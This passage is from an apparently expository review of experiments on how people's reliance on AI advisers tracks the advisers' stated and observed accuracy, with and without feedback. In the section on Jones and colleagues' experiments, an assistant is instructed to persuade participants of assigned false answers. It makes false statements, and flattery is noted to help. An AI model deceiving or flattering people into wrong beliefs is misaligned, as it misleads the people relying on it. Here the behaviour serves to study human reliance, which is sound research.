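The stated figure still affected the follow rate over the last 20 dates, but it accounted for only 1.4% of the variation between people, down from 6.1%. On the same assumption about spread, the gap between the clusters shrank from about 17 points to 8, and the slope from 0.6 to 0.3. People had good reason to keep giving the figure some weight, because 20 dates are a small sample. A model that is right 90% of the time in the long run has about a 13% chance of scoring 80% or less on 20 dates.

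A second experiment, with 757 people, tested what happens when the observed score is much lower or much higher. Participants read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate, then saw it score either 55% or 100% on the first 20 dates, with about 189 people in each of the four conditions. The stated accuracy had almost as large an effect as before among those who saw a perfect score, with a slope of about 0.5, but no detectable effect among those who saw 55% (p = .515).

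A bad record seems to outweigh a high stated accuracy more readily than a good record outweighs a low one. A model that is really 90% accurate would score 55% or less on 20 dates only about once in 17,000 tries, so people who read 90% and then saw that score had good reason to stop believing the figure. People who read 60% and then saw a perfect score had just as much reason to disbelieve it, because a model that is really 60% accurate would get all 20 right only about once in 27,000 tries. Yet they still followed the model less than people who had read 90%.

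This result is uncertain for two reasons. Yin and colleagues do not compare the 55% and 100% versions directly, because the two used different dates. With about 189 people per condition, the data for the 55% version are also compatible with a slope of up to about 0.3. In the third experiment, where the stated accuracies were further apart (50% and 90%), the stated figure still mattered after people had seen the model score 55%.

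### The effect of observed accuracy

The third experiment varied the accuracy that participants observed. Its 1,042 participants were split into six conditions of about 174 each. They read that the model was 50% or 90% accurate, then saw it get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. For the last 20 dates, everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of which were right.

That last step makes this the cleanest test of the three, because the recommendations were identical by the time the researchers measured reliance. Any difference in how often people followed them must reflect what people had come to think of the model or of their own ability.

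People who had seen the model score higher followed it more often, whichever figure they had read at the start (p < .001 for both). The published statistics imply that the observed score accounted for 7–8% of the variation in follow rates. Assuming the same spread, people who had seen a perfect score followed the model in about 22 more of every 100 disagreements than those who had seen 55%. This means the follow rate rose by about 0.5 percentage points for each extra percentage point in the observed score, with sampling error of roughly 0.1 either way.

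Raw agreement would have shown a much weaker response, with the observed score accounting for only 1–2% of the variation.

Yin and colleagues used their first two experiments to test three explanations of how people used the feedback. People might compare the model's observed score with its stated accuracy, their own score with its stated accuracy, or their own score with its observed score. If they made the first comparison, people who had read 95% and saw 80% should have followed the model less, but they did not. If they made the second, people whose own score was above the stated accuracy but below 80% should have followed it less, for example someone who read 60%, scored 70% and saw the model score 80%. In the 60% groups, the follow rate of such people instead rose by 15 points among the 75 on flat pay and 11 points among the 71 who earned bonuses.

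That leaves the third explanation, that people compared the model's accuracy with their own, as the step rule requires. They seem to have made this comparison but acted on it only in part. However, people who had read that the model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 55% did not follow it more afterwards, even when they had scored lower themselves. The analysis was also exploratory, and because everyone saw the feedback screen, some of the general rise in reliance may have come from growing used to the model.

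In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) later added a third kind of information, the confidence that a model reports for each prediction. They found that the model's stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence than its confidence on whether people followed it, especially once people had seen it perform. This supports the earlier finding that overall accuracy affects reliance.

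### Bidding for a generative system

The speed-dating model gave yes-or-no predictions. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people respond the same way to a generative tool, which drew diagrams from written instructions. The study randomly assigned 577 US adults to see the tool fail on one, three or five of ten demonstration tasks, with about 192 people at each failure rate. At each rate, the failures came either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones, making six conditions of about 96 people.

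Before each demonstration, participants guessed whether the tool would succeed, and afterwards they saw a summary of its record. They then bid for the chance to use it on a series of new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. For each diagram the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Participants learned the results of their attempts only at the end.

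Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five, and both drops were statistically significant. Bids did not differ reliably between failures on easy and hard diagrams (23 and 25 cents, p = .161), although the researchers had expected failures on easy ones to put people off more.

Bids can be put on a scale similar to follow rates by converting them to expected success rates. Someone who cares only about the money and expects the tool to succeed nine times in ten should bid 45 cents for a 50-cent prize. A bid of 27 cents therefore implies an expected success rate of 54%, and a bid of 21 cents implies 42%. The best and worst tools differed by 40 percentage points in accuracy and 12 points in implied success rate, so the slope is 0.3, with sampling error of about 0.1 either way.

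Ten demonstrations are too few to establish a tool's accuracy, but this explains only a little of the shortfall. A person who starts with no opinion should estimate the success rate at about 83% after seeing nine successes in ten, because the run may have been lucky, and at 50% after seeing five. That gives a slope of about 0.83. For the slope to be 0.3, participants' prior opinions would have to be as strong as if they had already watched about 23 other attempts. This is possible, since many of them will have used AI tools before.

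It is harder to say whether people bid too little for the good tool or too much for the bad one. If the demonstrations were a fair guide, the right bids were 45, 35 and 25 cents, so participants bid about right for the worst tool and far too little for the best. But they also had to write the instructions themselves. If they expected to write usable instructions only half the time, the right bids were 22.5, 17.5 and 12.5 cents, so they bid too much for every tool, especially the worst. The slope is too shallow on either assumption, since the correct slope would be 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

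### Telling people how good the system is

In the speed-dating experiments, a higher stated accuracy made people follow the model more. Other experiments that disclosed accuracy have found weaker effects, or effects in only one direction.

The weakest comes from a face-matching task. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, showed 94 people, recruited through German universities, four blocks of 48 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. In one block, participants had no help. In the other three, they saw a face-recognition system's verdict together with the photographs, under a label that gave its accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown. The labels were fictitious. All three blocks used the same system, and about 93% of its verdicts were right. Participants received no feedback.

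The label made no reliable difference to how many pairs people judged correctly. This result could hide an effect on reliance, because a lower figure could have made people reject more right verdicts and more wrong ones, with the two effects cancelling out. For a typical participant and a typical pair, the published statistical model implies that people followed 95% of right verdicts under the 95% label and 94% under the 70% label. For wrong verdicts, the figures were 27% under the 95% label and 21% under the 70% label. Both differences are consistent with people relying slightly less on a system with a worse label, but neither was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .066 and .191). The comparison for wrong verdicts is especially uncertain because only 14 of the pairs came with one.

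People can match most faces without help, so the label could only slightly change how often they agreed with correct verdicts. Its effect is easier to see with wrong verdicts, where the slope was about 0.26.

Even so, the label should have mattered a great deal in this task. Without help, 30 of the 94 participants did better than the system's 93%, and earlier studies put human error on this kind of task at 10–20%. A system that is right 70% of the time is clearly worse than most people at matching faces, while one that is right 95% of the time is better than most. The two labels therefore fell on either side of most participants' own accuracy, which is where the ideal follow rate changes most. Perhaps participants did not believe the figures, or did not know how good they were themselves. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching study, by Carragher and Hancock (2023), in which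 people did rely more on the better of two very different systems, even when they weren't told the accuracy of either. Those participants could have noticed that one system made more obvious mistakes.

Telling people more about the AI also failed to make them treat its recommendations the way probability theory would suggest. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 people looked at 160 photographs and reported how likely it was that each person pictured was over 21. An AI assistant then gave a recommendation, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and participants could revise their answer. About half were told nothing about the AI. The others were told how it had been trained, how accurate it was overall, and how often it gave each recommendation for people who really were over or under 21, which was all the information they needed to calculate how much to revise their answer.

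Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time for both age groups and it says "over 21". Someone who had put the chance at 50% should move to 80%, a shift of 30 points. Someone who had put it at 5% should move only to about 17%, a shift of 12 points, because they had strong reasons for thinking otherwise. Participants instead moved furthest when the AI contradicted a belief they held strongly, and less when they had been unsure. The researchers found this pattern in both groups of participants, so the extra information did not remove it. The experiment used only one AI, so it cannot give a slope, but it suggests that slopes are shallow partly because people who know a system's accuracy do not know what it implies for the case in front of them.

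Making a system's accuracy easier to understand may not be enough either. He and Buijsman used analogies to explain a system's stated accuracy to people making predictions about loans. The analogies did not produce appropriate reliance, and participants still followed the system too little. The researchers suspected that participants overestimated their own ability at the task. If so, participants understood the system's accuracy well enough but misjudged how it compared with their own.

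Disclosure helped more in an experiment on detecting lies. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) compared AI advisers of low, medium and high quality, with and without information about their accuracy. Participants made a first guess, saw the AI's guess and could switch to it. Those who were not told the AI's accuracy relied on it more, but this did not make their final answers more accurate. Overall, people who were told the AI's accuracy did better than they had on their own, whereas the gain for those who were not told was not statistically significant. Disclosure protected people by making them follow the AI less when following it would have made their answers less accurate.

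The effect of disclosing an AI's accuracy therefore depends on how accurate people assume it is when they are told nothing. In the speed-dating experiment, people who saw no figure behaved like those who saw 60% or 70%, so a figure of 90% raised reliance. In the lie-detection experiment, people overestimated the AI's accuracy, so disclosing the true figure lowered reliance. In the face-matching experiment, results under the "unknown" label were close to those under the 95% label, which suggests that people expected face recognition to work well. Publishing the accuracy of a mediocre system may therefore reduce reliance in fields where people expect AI to be good and leave it unchanged where they expect little.

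### A drilling game in which people ignored the bad system

Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*. Their 435 participants played an online oil-drilling game. Each player had 25 clicks to earn as much as possible on a board of 1,024 cells with hidden yields. Drilling in forest had a known cost, while drilling in desert was free. Neighbouring cells had similar yields, so it was worth drilling near a good find.

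Each person played three boards, with a system of low, medium or high accuracy suggesting where to click next. The order of the boards and systems varied. The high-accuracy system estimated the yields from 20 random test drills and suggested a cell it expected to be in the best fifth. The researchers made the other two systems by shifting these suggestions at random, usually a short distance for the medium-accuracy system and a longer one for the low-accuracy system. Players were also in four groups of roughly 109, which differed in how much it cost to drill in forest and whether the system took that cost into account. A control group of 27 people played without any suggestions.

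Solans and colleagues measured reliance by the distance between the suggested cell and the one the player clicked. Players stayed closest to the suggestions of the most accurate system. After the first click, the distance for the least accurate system was about the same as between two cells picked at random (16.6 cells), which means players had largely stopped following its suggestions. The researchers describe this behaviour as mostly rational.

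The measure Solans and colleagues used overstates how closely reliance followed accuracy. It has the same fault as raw agreement, because a player who finds the richest part of the board without help will click near an accurate system's suggestions without having read them, and further from a poor system's. Their baseline was the distance between random points, which is a poor guide to what a competent player would do alone. A proper baseline would have been the distance between the control group's clicks and the suggestions, which that group never saw. The result for the worst system is more secure, since anyone who had followed its suggestions would have clicked on or near them.

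It is also unclear how much reliance would have been right. A median click on the high-accuracy system's suggestions would have earned 74 points, compared with 48 for the medium system and 33 for the low one, and unaided players beat even the best system on every board. By the rule for yes-or-no decisions, players should have ignored all three systems. But a suggestion in this game is also an easy way to explore. If a player finds oil at the suggested spot, they can stop following the system and drill nearby. Players with suggestions did better than those without on all three boards, with median scores of 88, 71 and 62 against 80, 66 and 61.

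The ratings players gave the system afterwards varied with its accuracy much less than their reliance on it did. On a 40-point survey of how acceptable they found the system, the median scores for the three levels of accuracy differed by less than five points. Many players gave the system moderate ratings even though they had been ignoring its advice.

### Comparing the slopes

The table lists the experiments that allow at least a rough comparison. The slopes for Yin and colleagues assume a standard deviation of 33 points between people. If the true figure were 50, the slopes would be 1.5 times as large, and if it were 25, they would be a quarter smaller. The ranges in brackets cover only sampling error.

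| Experiment | People (per condition) | Accuracy levels | Measure | Slope | Lowest reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, first, before feedback | 1,994 (about 200) | stated: none, 60, 70, 90, 95% | follow rate | 0.6 (0.5 to 0.7) | at least 20% |
| Same, after seeing the model score 80% | same people | same | follow rate | 0.3 (0.2 to 0.4) | at least 20% |
| Second, after seeing 55% | 757 in both versions (about 189) | stated: 60, 90% | follow rate | 0.1 (−0.1 to 0.3) | at least 22% |
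| Second, after seeing 100% | as above | stated: 60, 90% | follow rate | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.8) | at least 22% |
| Third | 1,042 (about 174) | observed: 55, 80, 100% | follow rate | 0.5 (0.4 to 0.6) | at least 15% |
| Anthis and colleagues | 577 (about 96) | observed: 50, 70, 90% | bid as share of prize | 0.3 (0.2 to 0.4) | 42% of prize |
| Kokje and colleagues | 94 (all in every condition) | stated: 70, 95% | wrong verdicts accepted | 0.26, not reliable | 21% |
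| Solans and colleagues | 435 (all used every system) | low, medium, high | distance from suggestion | cannot be calculated | close to none |

The lowest follow rates in the first five rows are lower limits taken from the scales of the published charts, and the true averages may be much higher. The limit in the third experiment matters most because it covers people who had read that the model was 50% accurate and had then seen it score 55%, which is little better than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question. They still followed the model in more than 15% of their disagreements with it. The 42% for the diagram tool can't be judged the same way, because a tool that draws the right diagram half the time is useful.

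Only the first five rows use the same measure. The bids depend on how people feel about risk and about their own instructions, and the face-matching figure includes people who would have made the same mistake without the system. The table leaves out a still larger experiment for a similar reason. In an annotation task with 2,784 people, Beck, Eckman and colleagues randomly varied the quality of the AI suggestions, the effort required and the payment for good work. They scored how accurately people corrected the suggestions, which reflects their skill at spotting errors as well as their willingness to rely on the system. People who viewed automation favourably relied too much on the AI's suggestions.

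Feedback most likely explains why the drilling game gave such a different result. Players saw the yield of every cell as soon as they clicked on it, so they soon knew how good the system's advice was. Yin's participants saw one summary after 20 decisions, and the face-matching participants got no feedback. Jones and colleagues also found that without feedback, a language model's persuasiveness did not vary with its record. But feedback cannot be the whole explanation, because people who bid for the diagram tool had seen the result of every demonstration, and the slope for them was still only 0.3.

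The size of the difference between systems may also matter. The worst drilling system earned less than half as much per click as either the best system or most players working alone. Players could see that it was useless without estimating its accuracy. The speed-dating model that scored 55% was only slightly worse than the typical participant, so people who kept following it lost little accuracy. Someone who is right 60% of the time and follows a 55%-accurate model in 30% of disagreements loses 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

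Payment explains little of the difference. The 10-cent bonus in the first speed-dating experiment had no detectable effect, although participants could earn at most $4 from it. The participants who bid for the diagram tool risked real money on each attempt and had one of the shallower slopes. Solans and colleagues paid their players mainly to keep them attentive and did not try to simulate high stakes.

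These experiments differ in task, feedback and measure all at once, so comparing them cannot show which of these explains the difference in slopes. A direct test would keep the speed-dating task, still measure how often people follow the model, and randomly assign some people to see the right answer after every date and others to see only the summary screen. If the slope rose well above 0.5 in the first group, the shallow slopes would mostly reflect how little people could learn about the model. If the slope did not change, the more likely cause would be how people judge their own ability, which a better record of the model's performance does not correct.

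## Learning a system's quality from repeated use, with and without feedback

Jones and colleagues ran nearly the same test with a conversational assistant instead of the dating model. In their third experiment, they randomly assigned some participants to learn the right answer after each conversation. Those participants then followed a good assistant far more than a bad one, while the others followed both about equally.

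### From an error to a change in reliance

A system's mistakes reduce a person's reliance on it only if the person notices them, attributes them to the system, lowers their estimate of its accuracy and acts on that estimate.

An error is easy to notice when it contradicts itself. Jones and colleagues asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. When the researchers told the model to argue for day 5, it gave up arguing for that answer in 54% of the conversations. Most errors are harder to see, because people tend to consult an assistant about things they don't know. They then have to wait for the outcome, which may come months later, as with financial advice, or never. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, the researchers withheld feedback because professionals often get it late or not at all.

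Even people who learn that an answer was wrong may not blame the system. A job application can fail for many reasons besides the assistant's advice. In the diagram experiment, participants watched the tool work from instructions attributed to someone else, so they could blame a failure on the instructions.

Third, people have to decide how far to revise their estimate of the system's quality. Four errors in a row are much stronger evidence than one, but people may revise too little in either case, or start from an opinion they formed on another task. Finally, they have to act on the new estimate. Nearly all of the participants in the speed-dating experiment learned that the model had scored higher than they had, yet on average they still kept their own answer in at least 40% of disagreements.

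Small losses at each step can together produce a shallow slope, without a large failure at any one step. If each of the four steps preserved three quarters of the response that the evidence warranted, only about a third would be left at the end (0.75⁴ = 0.32).

### Five conversations with feedback

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 123 psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. They got 49% right. Each then discussed five of the questions with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and told to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer. The participants knew only that their "advisor" might not always be correct. The first four conversations covered questions that the participant had answered very confidently, two of them correctly and two incorrectly. After each conversation, participants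 answered the question again and saw the correct answer.

In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's first answer, so the share of participants who switched is the follow rate. It was 95% for the assistant that had been right all four times, 80% for the one that had been right twice and 61% for the one that had never been right. The best and worst assistants differed by 100 points in accuracy and 34 points in follow rate, which gives a slope of 0.34 (about 0.17 to 0.51, allowing for sampling error alone).

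The ideal slope here is about 1. The fifth question was the one each participant had felt least sure of among either their right or their wrong answers, and half of the participants had answered it correctly. Participants should have followed an assistant with a perfect record, but not one that had been wrong four times out of four. They came close to the ideal with the good assistant. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the bad one, which 61% of them still followed.

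During the first four conversations, experience mostly reduced reliance on the assistant. When the assistant disagreed with participants, the rate at which it persuaded them rose from 80% to 95% if it was always right, but fell from 77% to 54% if it was right half the time and from 56% to 35% if it was always wrong. The always-wrong assistant's rate rose to 61% in the fifth conversation, probably because the question switched to one that participants felt unsure about.

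People responded to the assistant's record and hardly at all to whether the answer it argued for was true. On the fifth question, it persuaded people 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for the true one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those who heard it argue for a false answer, 96% accepted that answer when the assistant had a perfect record, compared with 71% when it had been right half the time.

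Participants' ratings afterwards suggest that the last step was weak. They rated how often the assistant had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, and their averages of 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6 put the three records in the correct order. They rated the assistant that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, even though most of them had just taken its advice.

### The same conversations without feedback

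The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students (50, 43 and 35 in the three groups) but did not show them the correct answers. The follow rates in the fifth conversation were 90%, 88% and 89%, which gives a slope of 0.01 (−0.12 to 0.14). Reliance also did not trend up or down in any group during the first four conversations.

Jones and colleagues had expected some learning even without feedback, because earlier studies with human advisers had found it. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to date historical events. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 is obviously ill informed, and one who says 1778 sounds well informed to anyone who roughly remembers the date. An answer to a two-option question gives fewer such clues, and a fluent argument can make a bad answer sound reasonable.

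People can also judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them when they are sure. Someone who is right on 80% of the questions they feel sure about will agree with a perfect assistant on 80% of those questions and with an always-wrong one on 20%. The experiment removed this clue. Every participant was wrong on exactly two of the first four questions, so the perfect assistant and the always-wrong one each agreed with them twice. The flat slope therefore applies to people whose confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. This was true of the students, who were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence (counting all four experiments), but it may not be true of an experienced accountant checking a tax assistant.

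*Learning from an Unknown DGP* supports the same conclusion with a different task. Participants judged ages from photographs without feedback, and as a group they showed no learning over the session.

The students resisted false arguments more than true ones. In the first conversation, before the assistant had a track record, it persuaded 88% of the students it disagreed with when it argued for the true answer and 54% when it argued for a false one. The students had been very sure of their own answers to these early questions. Pooling first and final conversations from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the advantage of true claims over false ones grew with people's confidence in their first answer, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%.

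Students who had rejected several of the assistant's false arguments still followed it on the fifth question as readily as anyone else. The researchers suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable, which would be a failure at the second step. But the students rated the always-right assistant as being wrong less often than the other two (3.0 against 4.0 for both), so some of them had apparently formed a lower opinion of those two without acting on it.

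### Why the choice of the last question matters

In both experiments, the last question was the one participants felt least sure about, which distorts the slopes. Their average confidence on it was 21% in the first experiment and 23% in the second.

Unsure people may change their answer without being persuaded. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of a random switch as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This averages about 40% for the final question of the first experiment. If 40 of every 100 people would have switched anyway, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 21 of the other 60 (35%), and the always-right one persuaded 55 (92%). This raises the slope from 0.34 to 0.57. The correction is rough because the 40% comes from a formula, as no group in the experiment answered twice without advice.

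In the second experiment, even the worst assistant persuaded 89% of people. That left little room for the best one to do better, so the experiment could have missed a real effect of an assistant's record.

The third experiment removed both problems and randomly assigned feedback. Its 420 students formed eight groups of 39 to 61, which differed in whether the assistant was always right or always wrong before the last question, whether students received feedback, and whether the assistant held a conversation or gave a single line of advice. The last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Random switching would account for less than 3% of decisions.

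With feedback, 67% of people gave up their correct answer on the advice of the always-right assistant, and 21% did so on the advice of the always-wrong one, a slope of 0.46. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a slope of −0.10 that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two slopes differed significantly (p < .001). The follow rates without feedback were in the middle of the scale, so a ceiling effect can no longer explain why they did not rise with accuracy.

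The 67% who deferred to the assistant acted reasonably on the evidence they had. Feedback had just shown them that two of their own four confident answers were wrong and that the assistant had been right every time. They gave up a right answer because the researchers had arranged for the assistant's first error to come at that point.

In the third experiment, feedback lowered reliance on the bad assistant by 27 points and raised reliance on the good one by 29, compared with the groups that got no feedback. The rise means the experiment only partly supports Jones and colleagues' conclusion that trust in language models starts high and is lost, not gained. A good record can raise reliance a great deal when people have a firm answer of their own, but it raises it little when they start out nearly convinced by the assistant, as with the low-confidence questions.

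### One-line hints and human advisers

Half of the people in the third experiment saw only a message from "The LLM Assistant" presenting one answer as correct, without reasons, instead of having a conversation. This format is closer to the recommendations in most other experiments. The hints persuaded 17% of people overall, compared with 42% for conversations. With feedback, 25% of people followed the always-right hints on the last question and 6% followed the always-wrong ones. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

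In percentage points, reliance responded less to the record with hints than in conversations (a slope of 0.19 against 0.46), but people also relied on hints much less, so their reliance had less room to fall. The planned test, which compared odds, showed no reliable difference between hints and conversations in how much the record mattered (p = .566). People seem to learn whether a source is usually right or usually wrong, whether or not it talks to them, and a conversation makes the source more persuasive whatever its record.

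In some conversations in the fourth experiment, another participant took the place of the assistant, which was now GPT-5. The participants were 386 US adults recruited online, of whom 263 made the decisions and the rest acted as advisers. All the decision-makers got feedback, and their adviser had been right either four times (a perfect record) or twice (a mixed record). On the last question, the decision-makers were 90% confident on average and right about half the time. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of the 63 people it advised after a perfect record and 55% of the 77 it advised after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51% of 70 people after a perfect record and 45% of 53 after a mixed one.

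So a good record helped the model and barely helped the human advisers. But this is a poor guide to how people treat human experts, because these advisers had to defend whatever answer the researchers assigned, which contradicted their own 48% of the time. Even when arguing for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model. A participant who sees that such an adviser was right may reasonably attribute it to luck. Whether participants thought the adviser was a human or an AI seems to have mattered less than what the adviser said. Participants could not tell that a human adviser was human (53% thought it was an AI), and those who mistook the adviser for an AI were about as easy to persuade as the others.

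The table gives the slopes from all four experiments. The ranges cover only sampling error, and for the third experiment they assume two equal groups within each row.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | People | Confidence in first answer | Follow rate by earlier record | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, conversation | yes | 123 | 21% | 95% (always right), 80% (half), 61% (never) | 0.34 (0.17 to 0.51) |
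| Second, conversation | no | 128 | 23% | 90%, 88%, 89% | 0.01 (−0.12 to 0.14) |
| Third, conversation | yes | 106 | 95% | 67% (always), 21% (never) | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.63) |
| Third, conversation | no | 97 | 95% | 38%, 48% | −0.10 (−0.30 to 0.10) |
| Third, hint | yes | 103 | 95% | 25%, 6% | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.33) |
| Third, hint | no | 114 | 95% | 19%, 16% | 0.03 (−0.11 to 0.17) |
| Fourth, model | yes | 140 | 90% | 90% (always), 55% (half) | 0.70 (0.43 to 0.97) |
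| Fourth, human | yes | 123 | 90% | 51%, 45% | 0.12 (−0.24 to 0.48) |

### How far these results reach

The main finding, that reliance followed the system's record with feedback but not without it, appeared twice, the second time in an experiment that randomised feedback. It is therefore fairly solid for these participants and this task. The first three experiments used students at one US university, with roughly 35 to 60 in each group. The fourth had an older and broader sample but no group without feedback, so only the student experiments show that reliance didn't follow the record without feedback. No participant earned anything for a correct answer.

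The assistant's task is a greater concern, because it was instructed to persuade and made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which it defended a false answer. An ordinary assistant's mistakes are unintentional, and it may argue for them less skilfully or drop them when challenged. The instructed assistant also gave up in 8% of conversations about false answers, and did so more often as the session went on. When it gave up, it almost never changed the participant's mind, so the follow rates for false claims would have been a little higher with a model that followed its instructions more consistently. Persuasion succeeded more often when the opening message flattered the participant, but the researchers did not vary flattery at random.

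Four conversations are enough to tell an assistant that is always right from one that is always wrong, but real products rarely differ by that much. A system that is right 70% of the time has a 24% chance of getting all four right, and one that is right 90% of the time has a 66% chance. Even someone who interpreted the feedback perfectly would often be unable to tell them apart. The slopes in the table therefore measure how people respond to blatant differences, and give little indication of how many answers with feedback people need before they notice an ordinary one.

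### How rarely researchers give feedback

If feedback matters this much, people in most of the literature had little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which had found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The typical study was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice. Only ten studies gave outcome feedback in any condition, and none randomly varied it. Only three of those ten looked at how people's use of the AI changed over the session.

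Berger and colleagues compared joint performance with and without feedback. They measured how much better or worse the human–AI pair did than the better of the two working alone, in standard deviations, so a positive value means complementarity. This measure averaged −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it. The estimated difference was 0.34, with a range that just includes zero (−0.01 to 0.69).

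The contrast was sharper in studies where the AI also explained its recommendations, at −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. Explanations may help only people who can check them against the truth. But the positive figure rests on 24 comparisons, its range includes zero, and studies with feedback differ from those without it in many other ways. The result held when the researchers adjusted for twelve other study features, but only one at a time. They describe their evidence as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

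Feedback can also improve joint performance without improving people's judgement of when to rely on the AI, because someone who sees the right answer after every case may get better at the task. In the formula for final accuracy, h + r(a − h), this would raise the person's own accuracy, h, without any change in the follow rate, r. Three studies for which Berger and colleagues had data on individual decisions are more telling. In these studies, people moved towards a better-performing AI over the session only when they had informative signals to learn from.

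### How far people revise, and what they carry over

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured the third step separately from the fourth. Its 240 participants used the same simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Each participant made 30 decisions in total, either accepting the AI's output or acting on their own. The researchers scripted the outputs so that the AI had a fixed accuracy in each task. They gave participants feedback along the way and tracked how accurate participants believed the AI to be.

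They compared these beliefs with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to combine an earlier opinion with new evidence. When a system is either right or wrong each time, the earlier opinion can be treated as a set of imaginary past cases. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen it get 7 out of 10 right. If they then see it get 3 out of 10 right, the combined record is 10 out of 20, so their estimate should fall to 50%. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required, which in this example would leave them at 60%.

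Slow revision alone could produce much of the shallow slope in the diagram experiment. Someone with no prior opinion should have had a slope of about 0.83, and revising at half speed would reduce it to about 0.42, not far above the 0.3 that the bids implied. But a firm first opinion could look like slow revision. Someone who held the same 70% as firmly as if they had seen 21 out of 30 should end up at 24 out of 40, which is 60%. Whether people revised only "half as far" as they should have therefore depends on how firmly they held their first opinion.

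Beliefs about the AI's accuracy also carried over between tasks. For every 10 points higher that people rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Two people who finished the grammar task believing that the AI was 90% and 60% accurate would start the trip-planning task 9 to 12 points apart, before seeing it plan anything. Biswas and colleagues treat a fresh start as the rational response, because the AI's accuracy in one task did not predict its accuracy in the next. But participants could not know that. They knew they were using the same system, and a system that does poorly at grammar may well do poorly elsewhere, so some carry-over seems sensible. It misleads people when a system is much better at one task than another, as language models often are, because a good record in the first task then leads them to rely on it too much in the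 second.

What people believed about the AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether they accepted its output, more so than it did for the students. Confidence in their own ability made them less likely to accept it, but this effect was reliable only when the researchers held their beliefs about the AI's accuracy constant.

### Errors on easy tasks

Anthis and colleagues found no reliable difference in bids between failures on simple diagrams and failures on complex ones. They had expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more, because a tool that fails at something simple seems less likely to manage anything harder. They also cite earlier work in which people judged a model less accurate when it failed on tasks labelled easy.

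That result doesn't rule out a real effect. Given the sampling error, failures on simple diagrams could have lowered bids by 3 or 4 cents more than failures on complex ones. The kind of error would then matter as much as two extra failures, which lowered bids by 2 to 3 cents. There is weak evidence that people noticed the difference, because their general expectations of AI fell slightly further after failures on easy tasks (p = .036).

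Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may also not mind a tool's odd weaknesses if they can see where those weaknesses are, as with a calculator that multiplies perfectly but cannot hold a conversation. In the demonstrations, all the failures fell at one end of the range of difficulty, so the pattern was easy to spot. Someone who spotted it should bid less for the kind of diagram involved in the failures and more for the other kind, and averaging the bids over both kinds would hide that adjustment. A commercial assistant whose failures follow no visible pattern would be a harder test.

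### What a single session can estimate

When reliance on an AI system changes with use, the system's measured effect depends on when researchers measure it. Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects, and an example with invented numbers shows how they are related. Suppose that on their 30th case, doctors are right 60% of the time if they have never had the system, 70% if they get it for the first time on that case, 66% if they have had it all along, and 57% if they had it for the first 29 cases and have just lost it.

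The immediate effect is then +10 points, from first-time use against none. The habituation effect, from long use against first-time use, is −4, which leaves a global effect of +6 from constant use. The skilling effect is −3, which would mean that the doctors had become slightly worse at working alone. Reporting only the +6 would hide that the system was losing its value because of something in how people had learned to use it.

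Averaging over a session obscures these effects. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 56% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. An average of the four conversations describes neither a new user nor an experienced one, and nobody knows what the figure would have been after forty conversations.

For several simple patterns of learning, Wang and Baiocchi also work out how large the carry-over error is when researchers randomise assistance decision by decision. In one pattern, people agree with the system more the more they use it, whether or not it is right. Over a long session the estimated gain from constant use then falls short by

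(1 − p)(2a − 1)β

where p is the share of decisions with assistance, a is the system's accuracy and β is how much full habituation raises agreement. With assistance on half the decisions, 80% accuracy and a 20-point rise in agreement, the estimate is 6 percentage points too low. If use instead makes people more discerning, so that they follow right recommendations 20 points more often and wrong ones 20 points less often, it is 10 points too low. In a third pattern people follow the system less each time they see it err. Wang and Baiocchi point out that this one requires quick, visible feedback, so it should not arise where users never learn the outcome.

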